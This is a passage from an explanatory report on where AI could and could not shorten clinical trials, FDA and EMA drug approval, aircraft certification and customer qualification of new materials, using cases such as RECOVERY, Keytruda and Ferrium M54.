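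Vendors often promise more precise gains than anyone has shown. Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026) found no traceable source for the common claim that AI makes recruitment 40% to 60% faster. Buyers should ask how many extra patients enrolled, since a tool can produce a long list of matches without bringing anyone into the trial. They can also check which suitable patients the tool misses, because staff will notice unsuitable patients on the list but not suitable ones left off it. Patients with sparse records may be the most likely to be missed.

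Other obstacles to recruitment have nothing to do with the records. Patients may be unable to afford the travel, and doctors may have no time to explain a study. One of the projects HHS announced in September 2026 aims to open trial sites in hospitals that have never run a trial, using AI to speed up the preparations. That could reach patients whom better matching at existing sites would miss.

### Using fewer patients

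#### Adaptive designs

In an adaptive trial, researchers can change the number of patients and the treatments as results come in, following rules they wrote in advance, rather than fixing both at the start as in an ordinary trial. They may stop early if the drug clearly works or clearly doesn't, drop a weak dose, or assign more patients to the treatment that is doing best.

The rules matter because repeated checking raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test the results five times as they accumulate, accepting a 5% chance of error each time. The chance that at least one test wrongly shows an effect is about 14%. Adaptive trials therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks, so that the overall risk stays at 5%.

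RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, shows how fast this kind of trial can be. It compared several treatments with usual care at the same time, and researchers could add or drop treatments without setting up a new trial. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and about 100 days later its leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They had compared 2,104 patients on the drug with 4,321 on usual care. The trial was fast partly because of its adaptive design, but also because hospitals were full of eligible patients, doctors filled in very short forms, and the trial measured deaths after only 28 days.

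Sharing a control group also reduces the number of patients needed. If four drugs each need 175 patients and 175 controls, four separate trials need 1,400 people. One trial with a shared control group of 175 needs 875. But if the patients in that group happen to do unusually badly, all four drugs will look better than they are.

An adaptive trial can also show that a combination of drugs works without showing whether the company's own drug contributes. I-SPY 2, a US breast cancer trial, found that adding two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin, to standard treatment helped patients with one type of tumour. Only 72 patients, counting all tumour types, received the combination, and 44 served as controls. A Phase 3 trial of 634 patients then tested carboplatin with and without veliparib. Tumours disappeared in 53% of patients who received both drugs on top of standard treatment, 58% of those who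 received carboplatin without veliparib, and 31% of those on standard treatment alone. This confirmed that the combination helped, but showed no added benefit from veliparib.

#### Trials without separate phases

A trial can also run from the first dose to the final result without stopping between phases. The best-known example is the cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda). Its first trial began in 2011 as a small safety study. When tumours shrank, Merck kept adding groups of patients until the trial had more than 1,200. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014.

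A continuous trial saves time mostly by removing the gaps between phases, such as the 25 months between rentosertib's Phase 2a and Phase 3. It would avoid much of that wait if the company already had the money and enough of the drug. But companies also use the gaps to study the dose. In 2021 the FDA began a project to improve dose selection for cancer drugs, because companies were often taking the highest tolerable dose into large trials when a lower one might have worked as well with fewer side effects.

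The FDA may also ask for fewer large trials. Companies have traditionally run two, but HHS says that under a recent draft guideline, one good late-stage trial with supporting evidence will generally be enough. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, it has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in both of two trials, so the evidence supporting a single trial has to be strong.

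#### Predicting each patient's outcome

Some of the variation in patients' results is predictable. In a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, for example, older patients with worse memory may decline faster whether or not they get the drug. A model trained on past patients can use each person's records from the start of the trial to predict how that person would do without the drug. Researchers then adjust each result for the prediction, which removes some of the variation and makes the drug's effect easier to detect.

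If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is ρ, the adjustment removes a share ρ² of the variance. The number of patients needed is proportional to the variance, so:

patients needed with predictions = patients needed without × (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of patients needed by 0.5² = 0.25, or 25%. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a drug that needed 175 people per group.

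| Correlation between prediction and outcome | Reduction in patients | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 175 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 159 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 131 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 89 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 33 |

The European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind, developed by the US company Unlearn, in 2022. Its main advantage is that a poor model does limited damage, because the trial still assigns real patients to both groups at random and errors in the predictions affect both groups alike. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3 instead of 0.5, a trial with 131 people per group will be too small and may miss a real benefit, but the poor predictions won't make a false finding of benefit more likely. The saving is often smaller than the table suggests, because researchers already adjust for simple facts such as a patient's starting score, and the model may improve little on that.

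Replacing the control group with predictions, or with records of earlier patients, requires even fewer participants but is much riskier. If the model predicts a decline that is 10 points too steep, a useless drug will appear to have a 10-point benefit, however many patients take it. A similar error occurred with rindopepimut, a vaccine for the brain cancer glioblastoma. In a trial with 18 patients, median survival was 26 months, compared with 15 months for similar patients treated earlier. In a later Phase 3 trial that assigned patients at random, median survival was 20.1 months with the vaccine and 20.0 months without it.

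#### SURPASS

A new US programme will try to combine these methods. ARPA-H, the HHS agency for high-risk medical research, launched SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials) on 30 September 2026. Teams that include a drug company will compete for up to five years of support (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). They will have to run trials without separate phases, analyse the data as they arrive and automate routine work. HHS is considering ending the traditional system of phases altogether (Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*).

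Daria Fedyukina, who manages SURPASS, sees no reason not to aim to cut the cost of clinical development tenfold and the time by at least half, but also says the savings are hard to quantify. These are targets for a programme that had not yet chosen its teams, not evidence of what such trials have achieved.

The earlier examples give a rough idea of how hard a tenfold cut in cost would be. Sharing a control group among four drugs reduced the number of patients from 1,400 to 875, and predictions with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it further to about 656, a little less than half the original number. To reach a tenfold saving, each patient would also have to cost about a fifth as much, or far fewer drugs would have to fail. Halving the time looks more plausible, at least for drugs that spend years between trials.

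Doctors for America's *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) objects that smaller trials and simulated controls could miss rare or delayed harms. The physicians' group wants ARPA-H and the FDA to publish in advance the standards a model must meet before it can replace human data. The objection about harms is sound, because better statistics can reduce the number of people needed to detect a benefit but not the number needed to reveal a rare side effect. Companies could collect some of the safety evidence after approval if regulators made sure they did.

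### Measuring an earlier result

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol after three months instead of counting heart attacks over five years. This makes the trial shorter. It also usually means fewer patients are needed, because cholesterol can be measured in every patient, while only a few will have a heart attack.

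Measuring a substitute for illness or death has worked especially well in HIV trials. In early trials, researchers had to wait to see how many patients developed AIDS or died. In the 1990s they learned to measure viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, and found across many trials that drugs that lowered it also prevented illness and death. The FDA began to accept viral load results at 24 weeks for early approval and at 48 weeks for full approval. Viral load works well as a substitute because the virus causes the disease and the drugs act directly on the virus.

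Irregular heartbeats proved a badly misleading surrogate for the risk of death. People who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, more than double the rate on placebo (26 of 743).

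Treatments that improve a surrogate must therefore also improve the outcome by a predictable amount; correlation between the two isn't enough. Researchers usually check this by gathering many past trials that measured both and seeing whether the drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Two research groups did this in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for a test that detects tiny numbers of remaining cancer cells. In April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 to support using the test as a surrogate. Trials can now use results from about a year into treatment instead of waiting several years for the cancer to return.

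AI can search scans, blood tests and data from wearable devices for new surrogates, and will probably find many measurements that predict who becomes ill. But few diseases have enough completed trials to show which of these also predict whether a treatment works. Even a surrogate that was reliable for earlier drugs may fail for one that acts in a new way, because the new drug could change the measurement without changing the disease, or cause harm that the measurement doesn't capture.

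### Replacing people with animals, chips or simulations

#### How accurate a model has to be

A stand-in for patients is useful only if it predicts what happens in people. Suppose 28 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 2 would succeed, as in recent years, and a model classifies 80% of the good drugs and 80% of the bad ones correctly. About 22 good drugs and 14 bad ones would pass. A company that tested only those drugs would run almost two-thirds fewer trials and lose about six good drugs. The model would be very valuable as a filter, but nearly four in ten of the drugs that passed would still fail in people, so it could not safely replace the trials.

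Accuracy also matters more than the number of candidates a model can screen. In 2016 Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between a model's results and human results by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even 100 times as many candidates. As with simulated prototypes, a more extensive search also finds more candidates that score well only because of the model's flaws.

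#### Animals

Animal tests predict harm to people moderately well. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues studied 150 drugs that had caused harm in people. Animal tests had shown 71% of the harmful effects. The study didn't count false alarms, in which a drug harms animals but would have been safe for people, so it can't show how often companies discard safe drugs.

Predicting benefit is harder. The FDA allows animal evidence to replace human trials of effectiveness only when such trials would be unethical or impractical. It approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018 partly because the drug saved most monkeys infected with a lethal dose of mpox virus, a close relative of smallpox. In a later trial, 597 people with mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo received tecovirimat or a placebo, and the drug did not heal their sores faster. This may be partly because the monkeys received the drug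 at a set time after infection, while people often seek treatment late. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit against smallpox, but it shows how much results in patients can differ from those in a controlled animal experiment.

#### Organ chips

An organ chip is a small block of plastic containing channels lined with living human cells. Fluid flows through the channels as blood flows through the body, and the cells behave more like those in a real organ than cells in a dish do. Researchers add a drug and look for damage to the cells.

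In 2022 scientists at Emulate, a company that makes these chips, and their collaborators tested 27 drugs on 870 liver chips. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that damage people's livers and raised no false alarms. This is impressive because those drugs had passed animal tests and reached patients. But the study tested only 27 drugs, so the true accuracy could be noticeably lower. A liver chip also can't show how a drug affects the brain or whether it cures a disease.

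#### Simulated patients

Computer models work best where researchers understand the process and have measured it in many people. In 2017 a group at Oxford simulated human heart cells and predicted which of 62 drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms. The simulation was right for 89% of them, compared with about 75% for tests on rabbit hearts. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator with 300 virtual diabetes patients in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. Developers still had to test the pumps on people afterwards.

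Some simulations have already replaced small human trials. Models of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs can predict what happens when a patient takes two at once. The instructions for ibrutinib, a blood cancer drug approved in 2013, included dosing advice based on such models for combinations nobody had tested in people. In this case, researchers already knew which enzyme breaks down the drug and had measured in people how some other medicines affect it.

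None of these models predicts whether a drug with a new target will cure a disease. One ambitious approach is the virtual cell, an AI model meant to predict how a cell responds to any change. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several such models and found that none predicted the effects of switching genes on or off on a cell's activity better than very simple formulas. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so newer models may well do better. But a disease like lung scarring involves many kinds of cell interacting over years, and a model of one cell covers only part of that.

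For now, regulators mainly want simulations and chips to replace animal tests. ARPA-H's *CATALYST ISO DRAFT* describes a programme to replace "poorly predictive" animal safety studies with AI models of human physiology. The FDA has also issued draft guidance on reducing animal tests, and HHS says one species may sometimes be enough where companies have usually tested two. These changes could bring the first human trial forward and perhaps make it safer, but would not replace it.

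### Better simulations or more human data?

People who expect simulation to replace most trials point to engineering, where companies once built and broke many prototypes and now discard most bad designs on a computer. They expect biology to follow as models learn from more data. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described a working virtual cell as a goal for roughly the next ten years. Supporters also argue that a simulation could be far from perfect and still improve on the present system, in which most drugs that pass animal tests fail in people. AI has recently solved problems that experts expected to remain open for decades, so today's weak results may be a poor guide to how well models will work in a few years.

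People who would first gather more human data reply that biology lacks the equations that make engineering simulations reliable. A model has to learn from examples, and for most new targets nobody has yet seen what happens when a drug blocks them in people. Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who campaigns for cheaper clinical trials, argues that AI makes human data more valuable because many new drug candidates will need testing. On this view, the best investments are simple trials like RECOVERY, faster ethics-board approval and wider sharing of results, including failures.

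The second argument is stronger for drugs with new targets, and the first for questions such as dosing and heart safety, where models have already predicted human results. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since cheap trials would produce the data that simulations need. The main disagreement is over whether a model can predict the effect of a treatment unlike any in its training data. Developers could test this by publishing predictions for 100 Phase 2 trials before the results are known. If 60% of the drugs they expected to succeed did so, and only 10% of the rest, companies would have good reason to cancel many trials. They would need much more accurate predictions before giving an untested drug to the public.

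## Getting permission to sell

A company whose trials succeed still can't sell its drug until a regulator approves it. In the United States, approval usually takes eight to 12 months from the day the company applies, which is short compared with the trials. Most other products, such as chairs, don't need approval before they go on sale.

### Why some products need approval

Governments mostly require approval when a product can do serious harm and either buyers can't judge the danger or other people bear it. Someone buying a chair can sit on it first, and can sue the maker if it collapses. A patient can't tell by looking at a pill whether it will damage the liver, and may never connect the damage with the pill. People living under a flight path have no say in which aircraft the airline buys. For many products in between, such as toys and radios, manufacturers test them against published standards,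 and the authorities check some products after they go on sale.

The US rules for drugs grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died. The company had broken no safety law, and the FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress began to require evidence that a drug is safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence that a drug works.

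### A US application from start to finish

A marketing application has five parts: forms and the proposed label, summaries, manufacturing data, laboratory and animal studies, and the human trials. It often runs to more than 100,000 pages. The company also sends the trial data so that the FDA's statisticians can repeat the analysis. The fee was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, though a small company can apply for a waiver for its first drug.

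The FDA first takes up to 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review. If important studies are missing, it refuses to file the application. Otherwise it sends the company a letter by day 74 with the planned timetable, as ProPharma's *What to Expect During the NDA Review Process* explains.

The FDA aims to decide on a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months of the filing date, or within six for a priority review. The filing check adds two months, for a total of 12 or eight. Priority goes to drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill described earlier, has priority, so Takeda can expect an answer in March 2027 instead of July. The FDA counts from the day the application arrives if the drug is a new version of a known ingredient, which saves two months.

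Doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists then review the evidence and send the company questions. If the company's answer includes a major new analysis, the FDA may add three months, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. Inspectors may visit the factory to see whether it can make the drug as the application describes. They may also visit some of the hospitals to compare their records with the trial data. The FDA sometimes also asks a panel of outside experts for advice.

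At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives preliminary first-round approval rates for applications filed the year before: 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones. A company that fixes the problems can apply again, and the FDA aims to answer within two months if the changes are small and six if they are large.

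After approval, the company has to report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, finish any further studies the FDA has required, and get permission before making major changes to its manufacturing. The FDA received 1,667 requests for such changes in fiscal 2025, a third more than its average over the previous five years. A company that keeps using AI to improve its factory will therefore keep needing the FDA's time.

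### The European route

In the European Union, companies submit most new kinds of medicine to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Teams from two member countries lead the assessment, which takes up to 210 days, or 150 for a faster review. These limits exclude the time the company spends answering questions, often three to six months in total. The European Commission then has 67 days to turn the EMA's recommendation into a legal decision. A standard application therefore takes about 12 to 15 months, slightly longer than in the United States. Companies usually apply in both places at about the same time, so the European review adds little to the wait for American patients.

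### The company's months and the regulator's months

The table separates the company's work from the FDA's. The company's times are rules of thumb, while the FDA's times are the agency's goals for a new drug.

| Stage | Who does the work | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Final checks on the trial data | Company | 1 to 2 months |
| Analysis and trial reports | Company | 2 to 4 months |
| Completing the application | Company | 1 to 3 months |
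| Filing check | FDA | 2 months |
| Review | FDA | 10 months, or 6 with priority |
| Fixing problems after a rejection | Company | Months to years |
| Second review | FDA | 2 or 6 months |

If AI halved the company's work before filing, the drug would reach the market two to four and a half months sooner. Halving a standard ten-month review would save five months. Either saving would be useful but small compared with the ten years of clinical development.

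Avoiding a rejection saves a drug much more time. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA studied 302 applications for new drugs submitted from 2000 to 2012. Among drugs that the agency first turned down and later approved, the median delay was 435 days, or about 14 months. If better preparation halved the share of standard applications that fail in the first round, from 32% to 16%, the average saving would be about 2.2 months per application (0.16 × 14). Better writing would achieve only part of this, because common reasons for rejection included doubts about the dose and about whether the trial had measured the right outcome, which a company has to get right years earlier.

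Making reviewers faster may not lead to earlier decisions either. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that review times largely reflect the FDA's goals. The estimated median time to approval in fiscal 2025 was 12.0 months for standard applications and 8.0 for priority ones, matching the goals for new drugs. A reviewer who finishes one task early probably moves on to another application. Patients would get drugs sooner only if the FDA also set earlier deadlines or made decisions before the existing ones.

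The FDA can review a product much faster when it puts other work aside. Pfizer requested emergency authorisation for its COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, with a target of one to two months per review. It could not review every drug this quickly with its present staff.

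### AI in the company's work

Drug companies already use language models to draft trial reports, write summaries and check that the numbers in the text match the tables. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, has reported that a system built on Claude drafts a clinical trial report in about ten minutes, a task that used to take more than ten weeks. Doctors and statisticians must still check the draft. If that takes two weeks, the company saves about eight weeks, provided nothing else holds up the application.

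Companies can also write much of the application before the trial ends, since the manufacturing and animal sections don't depend on its results. This limits how much time AI can save at the end. It may be more useful to have a model read the whole application as a critical reviewer would, months before filing, while there is still time to collect missing data.

### AI at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists its early uses as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing trial plans and choosing which factories to inspect first. Some staff found it clunky, and early versions described studies that didn't exist.

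In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can also draft documents, analyse data and draw charts. The agency had moved more than 40 separate data sources into one platform, HALO, and begun connecting it to Elsa so that staff can search past applications without uploading each file by hand. This could help a reviewer check, for example, whether similar drugs caused the same side effect. The FDA says its experts verify the inputs, the analysis and the way staff use the output.

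Athni warns that a mistake in a shared system could spread to many parts of a review, and that reviewers who mostly read summaries may lose the ability to notice errors. Neither the FDA's announcement nor Athni reports a measured effect on approval times.

The number of AI uses that the FDA reports rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). But the commissioner who championed Elsa has since resigned, and the chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have left. Bilodeau quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI, as saying that it is unclear who now leads the work across the agency. The tools remain in use, and the FDA (2026) now lists them under "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must use instead of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order of September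 2026.

### When the FDA will rely on evidence from AI

A company doesn't have to defend the AI that found its drug, because the trials test the molecule however someone came up with it. It does have to defend an AI model whose output forms part of the evidence. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out how. This draft guidance excludes drug discovery and the drafting of applications, as long as the drafting doesn't affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of study results. For everything else, it recommends seven steps:

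1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define exactly what the model will do, and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Judge the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is reliable enough for this job.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the guidance's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every patient in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after taking it. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home. The choice would rely only on the model, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high.

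In the other example, cameras and an AI model check whether vials of an injected drug contain the right amount. A wrong amount could also harm patients, but because staff measure a sample from every batch as well, the decision relies less on the model and the risk is medium. Pairing a model with a cheap independent check may therefore get AI evidence accepted sooner than trying to prove that the model is almost never wrong.

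The FDA may ask for details of a high-risk model's design, training data and tests. The data should represent the patients or factory the model is meant for. Performance can worsen when conditions change, so the company may have to keep testing the model after approval.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026) still described the document as a draft on 22 October 2026, about 18 months after the public comment period closed. Even a final version would be advice, not law. The FDA handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, so the lack of final guidance doesn't stop companies from using AI, but it does make it harder to predict what a reviewer will ask for. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, according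 to Al-Faruque's *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (2026). These should help a company that wants to use the same model in its applications to both agencies, but they are much less specific than the seven steps.

### What happens when applications outnumber reviewers

If an agency can review 100 applications a year but receives 120, its backlog grows by 20 a year and reaches 100 after five years. A new application then waits a year before anyone opens it, even though each review takes no longer than before.

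If AI now raised the agency's capacity to 120 applications a year, the backlog would stop growing but would not shrink. A new application would still wait ten months (100 ÷ 120 of a year). To clear the backlog within two years, the agency would need to review 170 applications a year. It would therefore need much less capacity if it expanded before a queue formed.

Priority reviews spare the most important drugs the wait but make the others wait longer. Suppose 40 of the 120 applications each year have priority and never wait. That leaves 60 places for the other 80. After five years, all 100 applications in the backlog are standard, and a new standard application waits 20 months (100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67 years).

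The FDA once had similar delays. Before 1992 its decisions took 21 to 29 months on average, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Congress then let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and the average fell by more than half. The current fee programme runs until the end of September 2027, so Congress will soon have to renew it.

The FDA's tobacco centre shows what can happen when applications are cheap to produce. R Street Institute's *From Queue to Quality* notes that the centre has a history of taking years to decide. By a deadline in September 2020, companies had applied to sell more than six million products, mostly e-cigarette liquids, because each flavour and strength needed its own permission. AI could cause similar surges wherever writing the application is the main expense. This is less likely for new drugs, because a company has to pay for trials first.

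Applications to sell new drugs have not surged so far. The FDA received 75 applications for new molecules and biological medicines in fiscal 2025, almost exactly its average for the previous five years. Applications of all kinds rose from 129 to 157, but remained below the 175 received in 2021. Drugs that AI helps to discover now will take years to reach this stage, which gives the FDA time to prepare.

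The FDA is short of staff. The government dismissed about 3,500 of its employees in April 2025 and later rehired some of them. In November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also has no permanent commissioner, and some analysts expect this to last for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The shortage had not delayed reviews of new drugs by September 2025. All 22 decisions made by then on that year's applications had met their deadlines, but most of the applications were still under review, and the figures don't cover 2026.

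### Permission to sell an aircraft

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer and the regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then provides evidence from calculations, ground tests and flight tests. In one test, the wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006 Airbus had to show that a full A380 could be evacuated in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, and 873 people got out in 78 seconds. The manufacturer also needs approval for its factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate.

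The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type can take five to nine years. Unlike a drug review, this period includes much of the testing, so the regulator's work takes up only part of it. Simulation can replace some tests once the manufacturer has checked it against real aircraft. An AI-designed wing would have to meet the same rules as any other.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. This shortens the queue but relies on the manufacturer's honesty. Boeing did not fully explain to the FAA how new software on its 737 MAX could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. If regulators let applicants use AI to check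 their own work, they will need a way to test those checks independently.

### Permission that a regulator can take back

For driverless cars, regulators can instead grant permission in stages and restrict it later. On 11 November 2026, California barred driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, Fortune reported that month. Waymo then paused freeway rides throughout the United States but kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

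In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The ban could be reasonable despite these figures, because a car that is safer than people on an ordinary day can still behave dangerously in a rare situation, such as a police roadblock.

Requiring full proof of safety before the first ride would also be impractical. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A company can hardly cover that distance without operating a large service.

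Granting permission early works best when harm shows up quickly and the regulator can stop it quickly. If a driverless car enters a closed lane, police see it the same day, and the company can take it off the freeway within hours. A drug's harm may take years to appear and may be permanent, so withdrawing approval is a much weaker safeguard.

### How strict should approval be?

People who want lighter approval requirements point out that delay also harms patients. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, each month of delay means more than 800 deaths. The victims are hard to identify, so an official who delays a good drug gets less blame than one who approves a bad one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews paid for by user fees had saved well over 100,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than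 about 56,000 years.

The right standard also depends on the disease. A useless drug is usually allowed a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from side effects against the harm from leaving a disease untreated. They found that the allowed chance should be about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only a little over 1% for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the FDA is too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others.

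People who favour strict approval have strong evidence too. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, after one trial gave promising results. A later trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The painkiller Vioxx went through ordinary approval in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

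Bad products can also make people distrust good ones. The Philippines gave Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine, to more than 800,000 children. In 2017 its maker, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had not had it before vaccination. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, and a large measles outbreak followed. Vaccination rates had already been falling, so Dengvaxia was probably only part of the cause of the outbreak.

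Some of this disagreement comes from confusing faster review with a lower standard of evidence. If AI helps staff read the same evidence in half the time, patients benefit without anyone accepting weaker proof. The main danger is that staff rush. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. The case for faster review is therefore strong as long as the agency has enough people and tools to do it properly. The case for less evidence is convincing mainly for deadly diseases with no good treatment, and only if someone makes sure the company finishes its studies after approval.

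### Why a person still signs

An official of the company, or its agent, signs the application and certifies that the data are true and accurate as far as they know. A deliberately false statement is a crime. US law gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs, and the secretary delegates it to FDA officials. If a company or patients' group challenges a decision in court, the FDA has to give its reasons.

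*How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners* (Delaney, 2026) sets out the position of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber wants faster trials and more use of AI, but also wants identifiable people to remain accountable for the conduct of trials and for patients' safety. People have a strong reason to check for dangerous side effects because a court can fine or imprison them for hiding one, which it can't do to software.

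Signing takes minutes, so abolishing the signature would save almost no time. The delay comes from the checks a careful person wants done before signing. If AI tools build a good record, that person may be willing to sign after reading less, without any change in the law.

Congress could go further and let software approve some narrow kinds of request by itself. Routine manufacturing changes would be a sensible place to start, because the FDA could compare the software's decisions with those of its staff on thousands of past cases. The law would still have to specify who pays if the software is wrong, and give companies a way to appeal to a person. New drugs are much less suited to automatic approval, because there are few past cases like them and an error may not become apparent until many people have taken the drug.

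## Customer trials, pricing and selling

A product that works and is legal to sell can still fail for lack of buyers. Before customers pay, they have to learn that it exists, believe it will work for them, fit it into what they already do and find the money. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reports trouble at each of these points, based on interviews with companies about AI tools. A head of procurement who gets dozens of pitches a day would rather wait for an existing supplier to add AI than switch to an unknown one. Other buyers dismissed tools that didn't connect to the systems their staff already used. A vice-president of procurement at a large drug company could see that a tool might speed up the team's work but didn't know how to justify the cost to the chief executive.

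### Qualifying a metal for aircraft

Qualification, the customer's own testing before it agrees to buy, is separate from a regulator's approval, though both may use the same data.

The steel Ferrium M54 shows how long the process can take. QuesTek, a small US company, designed it on computers for the US Navy, which wanted it for a training jet's hook shank, the arm that carries the hook for landing on an aircraft carrier. The *Materials Innovation Case Study* from NIST, the US standards institute, divides the work into four stages.

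| Stage | Approximate length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design, from January 2007 | 8 months | Setting requirements and choosing a composition by computer |
| Development | 28 months | Small melts, a 1,500-pound batch, heat-treatment tests |
| Manufacturing | 54 months | Three 12-ton batches, strength data, trial parts |
| Deployment, to December 2015 | 16 months | Making the first parts the Navy ordered |

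Design took about 8 of these 106 months, so a computer that designed the steel overnight would have cut the time to finished parts by less than 8%.

QuesTek spent some of the remaining time waiting, because it had no large furnace and had to fit its 1,500-pound batch around another company's production. Finding money for the next stage also caused delays. Later, the machining company had trouble cutting the finished parts, partly because it had practised on a softer version of the steel.

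Collecting strength data is slow too. Aircraft designers need a strength figure that almost every piece of the metal will exceed. The strictest kind requires 95% confidence that at least 99% of pieces are stronger. As in process validation, this takes about 300 test pieces if the company makes no assumptions about how strength varies, and the weakest piece sets the figure. The pieces must also come from ten separate batches. *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full set of data costs more than $1 million and takes more than 18 months.

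QuesTek shortened the wait by using a model and data from three batches to predict the ten-batch figures. The prediction gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for three trial parts before the official figures existed, though it didn't replace those figures. AI predictions could similarly let customers for many products start the next step while the tests continue.

M54 took six years to develop and qualify, according to a company release on Airframer. NIST counts four years to the first commercial sale and three more to formal qualification. Both figures are shorter than the usual 10 to 20 years for a new material, but the Navy still waited nearly nine years for its first full set of parts.

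Customers also have to requalify a product when its maker changes something. For 3D-printed metal parts, Glaessgen and colleagues report that even a new machine or a software upgrade can require several months of tests. They want validated computer models to replace some of this testing. Aircraft companies already use such models to develop materials, but regulators and the companies' own chief engineers don't yet trust them as evidence for qualification.

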